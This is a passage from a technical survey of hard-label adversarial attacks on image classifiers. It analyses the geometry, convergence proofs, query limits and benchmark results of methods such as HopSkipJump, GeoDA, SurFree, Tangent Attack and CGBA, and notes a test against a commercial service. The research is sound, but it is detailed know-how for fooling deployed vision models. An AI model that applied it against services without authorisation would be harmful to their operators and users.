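| 0.1 | 17 of 20 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 12 | 13 |

Wang and colleagues report that Triangle Attack succeeded more often in 500 queries than the best other attack did in 1,000. This is true at the limit of 0.05, where GeoDA succeeded on 14 images, but at 0.01 the two attacks tied at 12. The test used 20 images, which is enough to show that the attack works on a commercial service but too few to rank similar methods.

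### An error in the theory and a proposed repair

Wang and colleagues justify their rule for adjusting α with a proposition that, for a fixed β, a larger α gives a smaller perturbation and a smaller α makes it easier to find an adversarial image. The first claim follows from the law of sines. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack* that the second is false for some boundaries.

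With β fixed, all the candidates lie on one line from x, and lowering α moves the candidate farther out along it. On a flat boundary this can only help, because the line never leaves the adversarial region after entering it. If the region is narrow or strongly curved, however, the line can pass all the way through it. A candidate beyond the region needs a larger α to get back in, but Triangle Attack lowers α after each failure, which moves the candidate farther away.

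In a second example, the attacker finds an adversarial image, but a closer one exists beyond a gap in the adversarial region. The first candidate in the gap fails, so the attacker lowers α again and ends up with the more distant image.

Both examples are drawings of possible boundaries, and Meng and colleagues do not measure how often real classifiers have such boundaries. They also suggest that the rule could use up every query without success. This seems unlikely with the published algorithm, which abandons a plane after two failed tests and keeps the current adversarial image. The mistake is more likely to make the attack discard useful planes than to make it fail entirely.

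Their repair, TARL, replaces the fixed rule with Q-learning, a method that learns from trial and error. The attacker keeps a table that records, for each possible value of α, how well raising or lowering it has worked. After each query, the attacker uses a reward to update the table, and it usually takes the action with the highest recorded value.

The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of the reward. In the text, the reward is 1 divided by the L2 distance from x for an adversarial image and 0 for a failure, but in the printed algorithm, the reward for an adversarial image is minus its distance. The algorithm's version would give every success a lower reward than a failure and teach the attacker to avoid adversarial images.

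Meng and colleagues gave TARL 500 queries and Triangle Attack 1,000, and tested both on 1,000 images for each of nine ImageNet networks. The table shows their results averaged over the networks.

| Limit | Triangle Attack, 1,000 queries | TARL, 500 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34.8% | 30.5% |
| 0.05 | 78.8% | 75.7% |
| 0.1 | 92.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 99.8% |

TARL did better than Triangle Attack only at the limit of 0.5, which allows a typical change of half a pixel's full range and so hardly restricts the attacker. At the strictest limit, TARL did worse on all nine networks. Both attacks did worst against two larger models, the vision transformer ViT-L and the convolutional network BiT-M, on which Triangle Attack succeeded 17.1% and 18.4% of the time at that limit.

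The new tests also cast doubt on Wang and colleagues' finding that Inception-v3 was the hardest of their five networks to attack, with 30% success at the strictest limit. In the larger test, Triangle Attack succeeded on 46.6% of the images for Inception-v3, the highest rate among the five networks. The difference is too large for chance alone, so the two set-ups probably differed.

Meng and colleagues present the small loss at half the budget as evidence that TARL uses queries more efficiently. But they do not report how Triangle Attack performs with 500 queries, and it may gain little from the second 500. In the Tencent test, Triangle Attack's second 500 queries added one success at the strictest limit and none at the other two.

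## What the convergence proofs establish and what queries can buy

HopSkipJump, GeoDA and SurFree all have convergence proofs. The main theorems for HopSkipJump and GeoDA assume that the attacker knows the boundary's normal exactly, so they don't cover estimating it, which uses nearly all the queries. Counting the possible sequences of answers gives a limit on how well any attack can learn an unknown normal from a given number of queries.

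### HopSkipJump with exact gradients

Theorem 1 of the HopSkipJump paper, by Chen and colleagues, describes an idealised L2 attack. In iteration t, the attacker steps a length of D/t^q along the true normal instead of an estimate, then returns to the boundary as usual. The theorem assumes that

- the classifier has two classes,
- the score difference S is twice differentiable, and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance in the region the attack can reach,
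- the length of the gradient stays above some positive number everywhere on the boundary.

Let ρₜ be the cosine of the angle between the line from x to b and the normal at b. It equals 1 exactly when the line meets the boundary at right angles. If q lies strictly between 1/2 and 1, the theorem states that

0 ≤ 1 − ρₜ ≤ c t^(q−1)

for some constant c, so ρₜ approaches 1.

The proof compares the squared distance from x before and after an iteration. Write sₜ = t^(−q) for the step as a share of D. In all but finitely many iterations, the squared distance changes by a factor of at most

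1 − c₁ sₜ (1 − ρₜ²)/ρₜ + c₂ sₜ².

The middle term is the gain from moving along the normal, and the last term is the loss from stepping away from x and from the boundary's curvature. Because the distance cannot fall below h, the total gain can exceed the total loss by only a finite amount. The losses have a finite sum when q is above 1/2, so the gains do too. But the steps sₜ add up to infinity when q is below 1, so the gains could not have a finite sum if ρₜ stayed a fixed amount below 1.

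The next claim in the printed proof, that each term shrinks faster than 1/t, does not follow from the sum being finite. For example, suppose a series has terms 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at positions t = 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on, and zeros elsewhere. It adds up to 2, but each non-zero term equals 1/√t. The finite sum still gives the stated rate for the best iteration so far, because the smallest value of (1 − ρₜ²)/ρₜ is at most the sum of the gains divided by the product of c₁ and the sum of the steps. The latest iteration probably converges too, because b moves less and less, but proving its rate requires a further argument.

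The algorithm uses q = 1/2, which the theorem excludes, but the gap is small. At q = 1/2, the penalty terms over T iterations add up to about ln T and the steps to about 2√T. If D stays bounded, the same argument bounds the best iteration's error at order (ln T)/√T, which still shrinks to zero.

The assumption of an exact gradient matters much more. In the running example, with h = 1 and D = 10, HopSkipJump's step rule with exact normals would reduce the distance to 1.35, 1.10, 1.04, 1.02 and 1.01 over the first five iterations. With an estimated normal of alignment 0.065, the first iteration reduces the distance only from 10 to about 9.4. The theorem therefore covers the easy part of the attack, and it doesn't give the number of queries needed.

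HopSkipJump's convergence proof also guarantees only a stationary point, where the line from x meets the boundary at right angles. The local minima in which the attack gets stuck satisfy this condition, so a stuck attack has converged in the proof's sense. The proof is restricted to two classes because, with more, an untargeted attack's S has kinks wherever two wrong classes tie, and its gradient is undefined there.

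### GeoDA on a spherical boundary

GeoDA searches from x along the estimated normal at b, and on a flat boundary with an exact normal it would finish in one round. For curved boundaries, Rahmati and colleagues state in Theorem 1 of the GeoDA paper that with unlimited probes the distance converges to h as long as the boundary's radius of curvature R is larger than h, and that each round eventually multiplies the remaining gap by a constant factor λ below 1.

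The proof treats the boundary as part of a sphere. Suppose x lies inside a ball of radius R, at distance h from its surface, and every image in the ball has the original label. The centre O is then R − h from x. Let θₜ be the angle between the search direction in round t and the direction of the closest boundary point. The search ends at a boundary point bₜ at distance Dₜ from x.

The normal at bₜ points along the line from O through bₜ, so the next search direction has an angle θₜ₊₁ equal to the angle at O in the triangle formed by O, x and bₜ. By the law of sines,

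sin θₜ₊₁ = (Dₜ/R) sin θₜ.

The same triangle gives the distance,

Dₜ = √(R² − (R − h)² sin² θₜ) − (R − h) cos θₜ,

which for small angles is approximately h + h(R − h)θₜ²/(2R). Near the end Dₜ is almost h, so each round multiplies the angle by h/R. The gap Dₜ − h depends on the square of the angle, so each round multiplies it by

λ = (h/R)².

With h = 1, R = 10 and a first search that is 60 degrees off, the distances are 1.765, 1.0107 and 1.0001.

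The paper prints a slightly different rate, (h/R)²(R − h)/(R + h). The difference comes from using R + h instead of R − h as the distance from O to x when applying the law of cosines to the same triangle. The two rates nearly agree when h is much smaller than R, but at h = R/2 the correct rate is 0.25 and the printed one is 0.083.

When x lies outside the ball and the ball is the adversarial region, the same calculation again gives (h/R)². Rahmati and colleagues only sketch this case, and their sketch mistakenly has the distance falling as the angle grows. Here R must exceed h. If R is smaller than h, small errors in the angle grow from round to round and the attack moves away from the closest point.

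Real boundaries curve differently in different directions. Near the closest point, the error along each principal direction shrinks by the ratio of h to that direction's radius of curvature, so the most sharply curved direction determines the final rate. The proof does not cover the earlier steps of a search on such a boundary.

### GeoDA's query schedule

Theorem 2 adds the effect of a limited number of probes. After T rounds with N₁, …, N_T probes, the paper limits the difference between the final distance and h to

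λ^T (D₀ − h) + γ (λ^(T−1) D₁/√N₁ + … + D_T/√N_T).

The first part comes from curvature and shrinks with every round. The second comes from sampling, and γ is close to √d. Errors in early rounds matter less because each later round multiplies them by λ, so the attacker can accept rough estimates at first.

Theorem 3 finds the division of the budget that minimises the second part. At the optimum, moving one probe from any round to another must not help. One more probe in round i reduces the error by an amount proportional to λ^(−i) Dᵢ Nᵢ^(−3/2), so this quantity must be the same in every round. If the distances Dᵢ are all close to h, it follows that

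Nᵢ₊₁/Nᵢ = λ^(−2/3).

The number of probes therefore grows by a constant ratio each round. Rahmati and colleagues use λ = 0.6, which gives a ratio of about 1.41, and start with 70 probes. At that rate, budgets of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries would last 5.6, 10.0 and 14.0 rounds, which match the reported 6, 10 and 14 after rounding. In the longest schedule, about 29% of the probes go to the last round.

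GeoDA's value of λ = 0.6 came from trying different values on ten images outside the 350-image test set. This value is hard to interpret as a measure of curvature. If λ is (h/R)², then R is only about 1.3 times h, which contradicts the low curvature on which GeoDA relies. A radius of 5,000h, as in the flattest slice that Fawzi and colleagues describe, would make each round about 85,000 times larger than the one before. Practically every probe would then fall in the last round, which is close to the single-round schedule that worked worst in GeoDA's tests. The schedule is best seen as a rule with one tuned setting that worked well on one network.

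The proof of Theorem 2 also contains a serious error. To account for a poor estimate of the normal, it multiplies the exact distance by the estimate's length. But the attacker has already scaled the estimate to length 1, so the product always equals the exact distance, and the proof omits the effect of a wrong direction.

The running example shows that the resulting bound can be false. On a flat boundary λ is zero, and for one round of 1,000 probes the theorem gives an upper bound of about 13.3 on the distance, with 95% confidence. But a search along an estimate with alignment 0.065 reaches the boundary at about 15.4.

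The schedule depends less on this error. When N is much smaller than d, the distance h/a, where a is the alignment, is proportional to 1/√N, as Theorem 3 assumes. There is still no proof that the large errors of early rounds shrink by the same factor λ as small ones.

### SurFree's convergence argument

SurFree never uses a normal, so its proof does not need to assume one. For a flat boundary, Maho and colleagues take d − 1 random directions that are perpendicular to one another and to the line from x to the first boundary point. These directions and the line together span the image space.

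After each search, the line from x to the new boundary point runs along the projection of the normal n onto the space searched so far. After the last search, the projection is n itself, so the attack has reached the boundary point closest to x, at distance h.

For a 224 by 224 colour image, this takes 150,527 directions. At ten queries each, that is 1.5 million queries, more than the 1.2 million the Boundary Attack used per image. The attack would improve faster if it began with the directions with the largest components along n, but, as Maho and colleagues note, the attacker does not know which these are.

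The published algorithm does not follow this procedure exactly, because it stores only 100 directions and, on ImageNet, draws them from a subspace of image frequencies. If it moves only within that subspace, it can at best reach the closest boundary point there.

For curved boundaries, Maho and colleagues compare SurFree to coordinate descent, which minimises a function by changing one coordinate at a time. They cite a 2012 result by Nesterov to argue that, on a smooth convex boundary, cycling through the directions many times leads to a local minimum. The expected convergence rate is essentially the worst-case rate of gradient descent. A gradient descent step takes more queries when the attacker has to estimate the gradient, and they leave open whether the convergence rate or the number of queries per step matters more.

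### Convex regions and worst-case guarantees

When a decision boundary is convex, how hard the attack can be depends on which side of it is the convex region. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies this for detectors such as spam filters. The attacker knows one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, and wants an accepted message as close as possible to the blocked one. The attack succeeds when the size of the change is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible.

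L is the number of binary-search steps needed to find the size of the smallest change to within a factor of 1 + ε.

| Convex region | Measure of the change | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | L1 | On the order of L + d√L are enough |
| Original label | L2 | Can grow exponentially with d |
| Adversarial | Any convex measure, including L1 and L2 | A randomised method needs a number polynomial in d |

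The L1 result has a geometric explanation. The set of all images within a given L1 distance of x has 2d corners, each of which changes a single pixel value. If all the corners keep the original label and that label's region is convex, every image in the set keeps it too. If one corner has a different label, the attacker has found an adversarial image at that distance. A binary search over the distance therefore finds a change close to the smallest possible. L is small because the search works with ratios, and narrowing a factor of 100 to a factor of 1.1 takes six steps.

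Like GeoDA's L1 solution, this method does not transfer well to images because a single pixel value can rarely change far enough.

A simple example, not from the paper, shows why the L2 problem can be so hard. Let the original label's region be a ball of radius 1 around x, with a flat slice cut off at distance 0.9. The region is still convex, and the closest boundary point is at the centre of the cut. Everywhere else, the boundary is at distance 1 and at right angles to the line from x, so any point there meets HopSkipJump's condition for a stationary point. A search from x finds the cut only if the cosine between its direction and the cut's normal is about 0.9 or more. In 150,528 dimensions, a random direction has a chance below exp(−60,000) of being that closely aligned. Probes around a point elsewhere on the sphere give no information about where the cut is.

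Real classifiers are unlikely to be this hard to search, since HopSkipJump and similar attacks succeed by using information that boundaries usually contain about where to search. But no proof that assumes only a smooth, convex original region can guarantee finding the closest point in a practical number of queries.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that if the original region is convex, every algorithm needs at least d queries in the worst case to guarantee a change close to the smallest possible. This holds for any convex measure of size, and in the running example it means at least 150,528 queries. Their work extends a 2005 paper by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, who attacked linear classifiers by estimating the whole boundary with d line searches. Nelson and colleagues search for the small change directly and need fewer queries, even in the linear case.

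### What N binary answers can reveal

A worst case may be rare, so the following calculation is for a typical case. It is not from the papers, and it assumes a flat boundary whose normal is equally likely to point in any direction.

After N queries the attacker holds a sequence of N answers, each +1 or −1. There are at most 2^N such sequences, even if the attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers. The attacker's method turns each sequence into one estimate, so it can produce at most 2^N different estimates. For any one of them, the chance that a random normal has an alignment of at least a with it is no more than about (1 − a²)^(d/2). The chance that at least one of the possible estimates is this good is therefore at most about

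2^N (1 − a²)^(d/2).

This is tiny unless a² is at most 1 − 2^(−2N/d). When N is much smaller than d, the limit is

a² ≤ (2 ln 2) N/d ≈ 1.39 N/d.

Averaging the probes, as HopSkipJump and GeoDA do, gives a squared alignment of about 0.64 N/d. No method can therefore get much above 2.2 times this value, which averaging would reach with 2.2 times as many probes. In the running example, perfect use of 1,000 answers could raise the alignment from 0.065 to at most about 0.096, which is still below the 0.1 that the line from x to b already has.

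At ten queries per direction, SurFree reaches only about 0.1 N/d.

The possible saving in queries is larger for very accurate estimates. The table compares the limit with the earlier figures for averaging on a 224 by 224 colour image.

| Alignment | Distance of a search from x, as a multiple of h | Answers needed at the limit | Probes needed by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 1,100 | 2,400 |
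| 0.20 | 5 | 4,400 | 9,900 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 31,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.91 | 1.1 | 190,000 | 1,100,000 |

The calculation does not show that any attack can reach the limit. It also counts each query as one bit. A classifier with 1,000 classes returns a class name, which could carry up to about ten bits, but close to a boundary between two classes the name is nearly always one of those two.

Making the probes perpendicular to one another recovers some of the difference when there are many of them. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive the exact expected squared alignment for N perpendicular probes on a flat boundary:

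(1 + 2(N − 1)/π) / d.

With 1,000 probes on the large image, this again gives an alignment of 0.065. With N = d, perpendicular probes give 0.80 and independent probes give 0.62.

Testing complete candidate directions one by one uses queries far less efficiently. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* analyses attacks that choose only whether each pixel value goes up or down. Its Theorem 1 gives a number of random patterns that is enough for the best of them to reach a chosen alignment with the gradient, and this number grows exponentially with d. For an alignment of 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image, with 50% probability, it is about 1.5 × 10¹³. (The paper prints 1.5¹³, which is only about 195.)

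That theorem is loose, and a normal approximation suggests that about 47 million patterns would be enough. But averaging reaches the same alignment with about 49 probes. Identifying the best of 47 million patterns provides only about 25 bits, so testing them separately wastes nearly all of the queries. Practical attacks of this type avoid this by flipping whole blocks of pixels and keeping the flips that help.

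*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) applies a similar idea to attacks on a distribution of inputs. The attacker does not know the training sample or the learner's random choices, so many different boundaries are possible. The paper's lower bound on the number of queries rises with a geometric form of entropy, which measures how varied the classifier's possible error sets are.

### Momentum, surrogates and prior knowledge

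Some recent attacks try to converge faster with estimates of the same quality. Xu and colleagues treat the attack as minimising f(θ), the distance from x to the boundary in direction θ. An earlier attack, Sign-OPT, estimates the gradient of f from binary answers and moves against it. Their own attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum by combining the current direction with accumulated past updates and estimating the gradient at a point slightly ahead.

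The paper proves that, if f is smooth and convex, an idealised version of the attack has an error of order 1/T² after T iterations. Its corresponding result for Sign-OPT is an error of order (ln T)/T.

However, f cannot be convex unless it is constant. It depends only on direction, so f(cθ) = f(θ) for every positive c. For any two directions θ₁ and θ₂, convexity would require f at the midpoint of cθ₁ and θ₂ to be at most the average of f(θ₁) and f(θ₂). As c shrinks to zero, the midpoint turns towards θ₂, so f(θ₂) would be at most that average and therefore at most f(θ₁). Swapping the two directions gives the reverse inequality, so the two values would be equal. The theorem therefore describes a simpler problem than the real attack, even when the boundary is flat.

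Even with the faster rate, the error bound also still depends on image size. The theorem's bound weights each iteration in proportion to the expected squared alignment of its estimate, which is about 0.64q/d for q probes. The error starts to fall as 1/T² only after the total number of probes, Tq, becomes comparable with d, up to a factor that depends on how smooth f is.

In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images, momentum helped on some networks but not others. The table shows Xu and colleagues' mean L2 perturbation sizes for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

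| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT (momentum) | 9.30 | 7.21 |
| ARS-OPT with probes from a subspace | 3.92 | 3.99 |
| ARS-OPT with two surrogate models | 3.05 | 3.23 |

In targeted attacks on the Swin Transformer, momentum reduced the mean perturbation size at 20,000 queries from 19.95 to 6.96. In the untargeted tests, prior knowledge made a larger difference than momentum. This knowledge came from two surrogate networks, whose gradients served as extra candidate directions. The advantage was greatest early on. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, the mean perturbation size was 9.91 with surrogates and 46.60 with momentum alone.

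This is consistent with the information limit, which applies only when all directions are equally likely before any queries. If the attacker knows that most of the normal lies in a subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions, the limit on alignment within that subspace is ten times higher for the same number of queries. A surrogate's gradient can provide a useful direction before the first query.

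*Contract And Conquer* (2026) proves that an attack with a surrogate eventually succeeds. The attacker repeatedly trains the surrogate on the target's answers, attacks the surrogate with full access to it, and queries the target with the resulting image. The proof assumes that every attack on the surrogate succeeds, that the surrogate's gradients are bounded, and that it fits every queried image by a clear margin. Each failed image then rules out a neighbourhood around it, so the failures must end. But the search region is a d-dimensional cube with 2^d corners, any two of which are a full width apart in the L-infinity norm, so the assumptions alone do not keep the number of rounds practical. Any large saving in queries again depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

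## Search paths for curved boundaries

GeoDA's restart searches along a single line from x in the direction of the estimated normal. Tangent Attack, CGBA, the Curvature Dynamic attack and TtBA estimate the normal in a similar way but combine it with the direction from x to b, so they can choose any direction in a plane. They therefore depend less on the estimate being accurate and the boundary being flat.

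### When a straight search overshoots or misses

In one example, the boundary is U-shaped, the adversarial region is inside the U, and x is just below its bottom. The attacker has a boundary point b on the right arm, where the normal points into the U, up and to the left, and follows that direction from x. If the U is wide, the line meets the curve to the left of the bottom, overshooting the point closest to x. If the U is narrow, the line passes to the left of the whole U and the label never changes.

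Reza and colleagues work through this case for a parabola. They assume an exact normal and put b where the line from x is tangent to the curve. Let h be the distance from x to the bottom of the U. If the radius of curvature at the bottom is 2h, b is 2.83h from x, and the straight search ends at the mirror image of b on the left arm, also 2.83h from x. The next round leads back to b. In any narrower U, the search finds no boundary point. In a wider U with a radius of 6h, b is 4h from x and the search ends 1.19h from x, 19% farther than the closest point.

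Narrow U-shaped boundaries are more likely in targeted attacks, because other classes enclose the target class from many sides. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can end in any of the 999 other classes.

Reza and colleagues plotted slices through the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks. Each slice contained the line from x to b and a normal estimated from 400 queries. The untargeted boundaries had low curvature, while the targeted ones curved strongly around narrow adversarial regions.

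### Tangent Attack

Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, keep HopSkipJump's routine but change the direction in which it steps from b. They assume that a hemisphere of radius R around b, on the adversarial side of the boundary, contains only adversarial points. The attacker can then step to any point of the hemisphere before returning towards x.

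On a flat boundary, only the direction of the return line matters. The line from x to b usually runs almost parallel to the boundary, and the more the attacker turns it towards the normal, the closer to x it meets the boundary. Of all the lines from x that touch the hemisphere, a tangent turns the farthest. In many dimensions there are infinitely many tangents, and Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the best one lies in the plane that contains x, b and the normal n. Its point of contact is

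k = b + R (e cos γ + n sin γ), where γ = arccos(R/D) − arcsin(h/D),

and e is the unit vector that points from b along the boundary towards the side of x. The theorem requires that R is no longer than the distance along the boundary from b to the point closest to x.

The tangent step's gain over a step along the normal depends on the ratio of R to D. In the running example with an exact normal, a step of length 1 along the normal reduces the distance from 10 to 5.07, and a step to the tangent point reduces it to 5.03. With a length of 5, the distances are 1.94 and 1.71. Tangent Attack uses HopSkipJump's step lengths, which shrink relative to D, so its advantage should come mostly from the first few iterations. By iteration 100, with an alignment of 0.065, both steps give distances of about 9.4, which differ by less than 0.1%.

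Ma and colleagues ran HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack on 1,000 images for each of four ImageNet networks, using the same number of probes in the first batch for both attacks. The table shows mean L2 perturbation sizes, with HopSkipJump's first.

| Network | Targeted, 1,000 queries | Targeted, 10,000 | Untargeted, 1,000 | Untargeted, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3 / 80.3 | 30.4 / 25.6 | 57.3 / 52.5 | 7.97 / 7.79 |
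| Inception-v4 | 93.9 / 78.7 | 31.0 / 26.0 | 63.7 / 58.6 | 8.91 / 8.91 |
| SENet-154 | 63.5 / 55.3 | 16.3 / 13.9 | 38.0 / 35.7 | 4.84 / 4.77 |
| ResNet-101 | 63.1 / 58.0 | 16.9 / 15.4 | 27.4 / 26.8 | 4.02 / 4.11 |

These results are consistent with the geometry. Untargeted attacks gained up to 8% at 1,000 queries and almost nothing at 10,000. Targeted attacks gained 8% to 16% at both budgets, probably because they start farther away and are still far from converging at 10,000 queries, so their early advantage has not yet disappeared. When Reza and colleagues repeated the comparison on ResNet-50, Tangent Attack's targeted median was 8% lower than HopSkipJump's after 5,000 queries but only 2% lower after 20,000.

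A second version of the attack replaces the hemisphere with half an ellipsoid that is narrower along the boundary than along the normal. This moves the tangent point closer to b and slightly farther from the boundary, so the point is more likely to stay adversarial if the boundary bends up into the adversarial region. On ImageNet, Ma and colleagues used an ellipsoid only 1.1 times as long as it was wide, and the results changed little. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, the mean perturbation size was at most 2.4% smaller than with the hemisphere.

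### CGBA

The radius from b to the tangent point meets the tangent line at a right angle. The tangent point therefore lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x to b, the same circle that SurFree searches. Tangent Attack tests only one point on this circle at a time. Reza and colleagues' CGBA, short for Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack, searches a whole semicircle, on the side to which the estimated normal points. Each iteration has three steps:

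1. Estimate the normal at b from 30√t probes.
2. Query points on the semicircle at 45, 67.5 and 78.75 degrees from the line to b, and so on, halving the remaining angle to 90 degrees each time, until one is not adversarial.
3. Repeatedly halve the angle between b and that point, keeping one end adversarial and the other not. The adversarial end becomes the new b.

The semicircle runs from b, which is adversarial, to x, which is not, so it must cross the boundary whatever the boundary's shape. A point at angle θ is D cos θ from x, so the new b is never farther from x than the old one. But it may be no closer if the estimate points to the wrong side or b is already a local minimum.

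In the U with radius 2h, where the straight search jumps back and forth at 2.83h, the semicircle meets the boundary at 1.12h. (The printed equation for this point has a plus sign where it needs a minus, but the solution is correct.)

CGBA also has an advantage on a flat boundary, because it keeps the information in b. The following calculation for the running example is not from the paper. The normal n has a component of h/D = 0.1 along the line from x to b and a component of 0.065 along the estimate. These two directions are almost perpendicular, so the squares of the components add up to 0.0142, and the part of n that lies in the search plane has a length of about 0.119. The closest boundary point in the plane is therefore at 1/0.119, or about 8.4. In general,

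new D ≈ h / √((h/D)² + a²),

where a is the alignment. GeoDA's restart discards the first term under the root and ends at 15.4. HopSkipJump keeps both terms but usually takes a step of the wrong length, which is why it ends at 9.4.

Squared alignments add across batches, so CGBA would need about seven batches of 1,000 probes to reduce the distance from 10 to 5. A single restart from x needs 9,900 probes to get that close.

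### CGBA-H for narrow regions

If the adversarial region bulges towards x, the closest boundary point in the plane lies inside the semicircle, at a smaller angle than the point where the semicircle leaves the region. Reza and colleagues developed CGBA-H for such boundaries. It first tests the point on the semicircle at half the angle between the line to b and the estimated normal, and keeps halving the angle until the point is adversarial. It then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to x.

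CGBA-H thus follows the same kind of path as Tangent Attack and differs mainly in how it chooses the angle. In iteration 100, Tangent Attack first turns by 5.7 degrees, while CGBA-H first tries about 45 degrees. In the running example, the best angle is 33 degrees, so CGBA-H fails at 45 and succeeds at about 22. It ends at a distance of 8.5, almost as close as CGBA.

Reza and colleagues tested the attacks on four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images per network for untargeted attacks and 1,000 image pairs per network for targeted ones. The table shows the median L2 perturbation sizes on ResNet-50. AHA is a targeted attack that uses the average of past queries to guide its random samples.

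| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Tangent Attack | 13.98 | 3.77 | 1.70 | 63.09 | 31.94 | 7.87 |
| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| AHA | – | – | – | 56.55 | 23.04 | 8.23 |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
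| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

The search path explains only part of CGBA's lead over HopSkipJump and Tangent Attack. Those two attacks searched all 150,528 dimensions, while CGBA and CGBA-H searched a low-frequency subspace of 9,408 dimensions. If the boundary's normal lies mostly in that subspace, the same number of probes gives up to four times the alignment between the estimated and true normals.

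The CIFAR-10 test is fairer because every attack searched the full space. After 5,000 queries in the untargeted setting, HopSkipJump's median distances on two networks were 0.203 and 0.206, and CGBA's were 0.184 and 0.167. The semicircular path reduced the median distance by 9% and 19%, compared with 62% in the ImageNet table.

The comparison with SurFree has less of this problem because Reza and colleagues also ran both attacks in subspaces of equal size, on 100 images. In the 9,408-dimensional subspace, CGBA's median after 5,000 queries was 1.49 and SurFree's was 3.02. In the largest subspace they tested, however, SurFree did better at 1,000 queries, with a median of 8.93 against CGBA's 10.49. These results support their argument that estimating the normal is a good use of queries, but only when the subspace is small enough or the query budget large enough for a useful estimate.

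They also improved the starting point of targeted attacks by trying 50 images of the target class instead of one. For each new image, the attacker moves from x towards it by the best distance found so far and queries that point. The attacker runs a binary search only if that point is adversarial, so most images take one query. This reduced the starting distance from about 85 to below 55, using about 110 extra queries.

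### The Curvature Dynamic attack

CGBA-H chooses its angle without estimating how much the boundary bends. Sun's Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack (CDBA) estimates the curvature in each round and uses it to choose where to search. After a semicircular search, the attacker has two boundary points in the plane, the old b and the new one. Many circles pass through both points, and the points closest to x on each circle form a curve. The attacker uses binary search to find where this curve crosses the real boundary. The crossing gives a new adversarial image and identifies the circle that fits the boundary. That circle's radius is the estimated radius of curvature.

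The extra search uses more queries, so CDBA stops the semicircular search early and tests one point on the new curve. If that point is adversarial, the attacker searches the curve. Otherwise, the attacker finishes the semicircular search. Another parameter flattens the curve to avoid local minima.

Sun also measured the angle between the estimated normal and the boundary's normal within the search plane. On 100 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, the reported error fell from 48 degrees with 10 probes in the first round to 38 degrees with 40. The reference normal was itself estimated, from 100 probes confined to the plane. On a flat boundary that estimate would be accurate to about 7 degrees, so most of the error comes from the original estimate. In the running example, the corresponding error is 57 degrees. The original estimate is good enough to choose a useful plane but a poor guide to the best direction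 within it, which is a strong reason to search the plane instead of following the estimate.

CDBA improves only slightly on CGBA-H. In targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet images with a ResNet-50, its mean L2 perturbation size after 1,000 queries was 62.8, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H and 89.1 for CGBA. With so few pairs, the difference of under 2% from CGBA-H could easily be chance. In a separate CIFAR-10 test that compared progress per iteration, regardless of the number of queries used, the unflattened curve did better than CGBA-H. Knowing the curvature seems to help, but the queries needed to measure it offset much of the benefit.

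### How curved the boundaries are

Sun's estimates are the most extensive curvature measurements from these attacks. Sun reports them as logarithms, with the current distance D as the unit of length. The table gives them as typical radii of curvature on standard networks, in multiples of D. A larger radius means a flatter boundary.

| Dataset and distance from x | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
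| CIFAR-10, below 1 | 5.3 D | 10.8 D |
| CIFAR-10, 3 to 4 | 0.31 D | 2.3 D |
| ImageNet, below 10 | 0.11 D | 2.0 D |
| ImageNet, 30 to 40 | 0.04 D | 2.4 D |

The targeted boundaries were more curved in every range. Ma and colleagues had suggested the opposite, that narrow, scattered target regions make the boundary locally smoother. They based this on the hemisphere working better in targeted attacks and the ellipsoid in untargeted ones. Those two versions differed by only a few percent, so Sun's measurements are better evidence.

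The smallest radii in the table are less certain. Each fitted circle passes through two boundary points, so its radius is at least half the distance between them. A radius of 0.04D is possible only if the semicircular search turned by less than about 5 degrees. So these estimates come from rounds in which the attack hardly moved, and they describe curvature on a much finer scale than the untargeted estimates do. The method also covers only boundaries that are flat or curve around the adversarial region.

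Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, appears to flatten the boundary. In targeted attacks on ImageNet at distances of 30 to 40, the typical radius was 0.04D on the standard ResNet-50 and between 0.45D and 0.84D on three adversarially trained ones. Ma and colleagues attributed the ellipsoid's good results on two such defences to increased curvature, but these measurements do not support that explanation.

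Even the untargeted radii are too small for a straight search to work when the estimate is poor. In the running example, the closest boundary point in the search plane is 8.4 from x, and the estimate is 57 degrees off. If the boundary in that plane were a circle with a radius of 2D, or 20, the line from x along the estimate would miss it. The radius would have to be at least 44 for the line to reach the circle.

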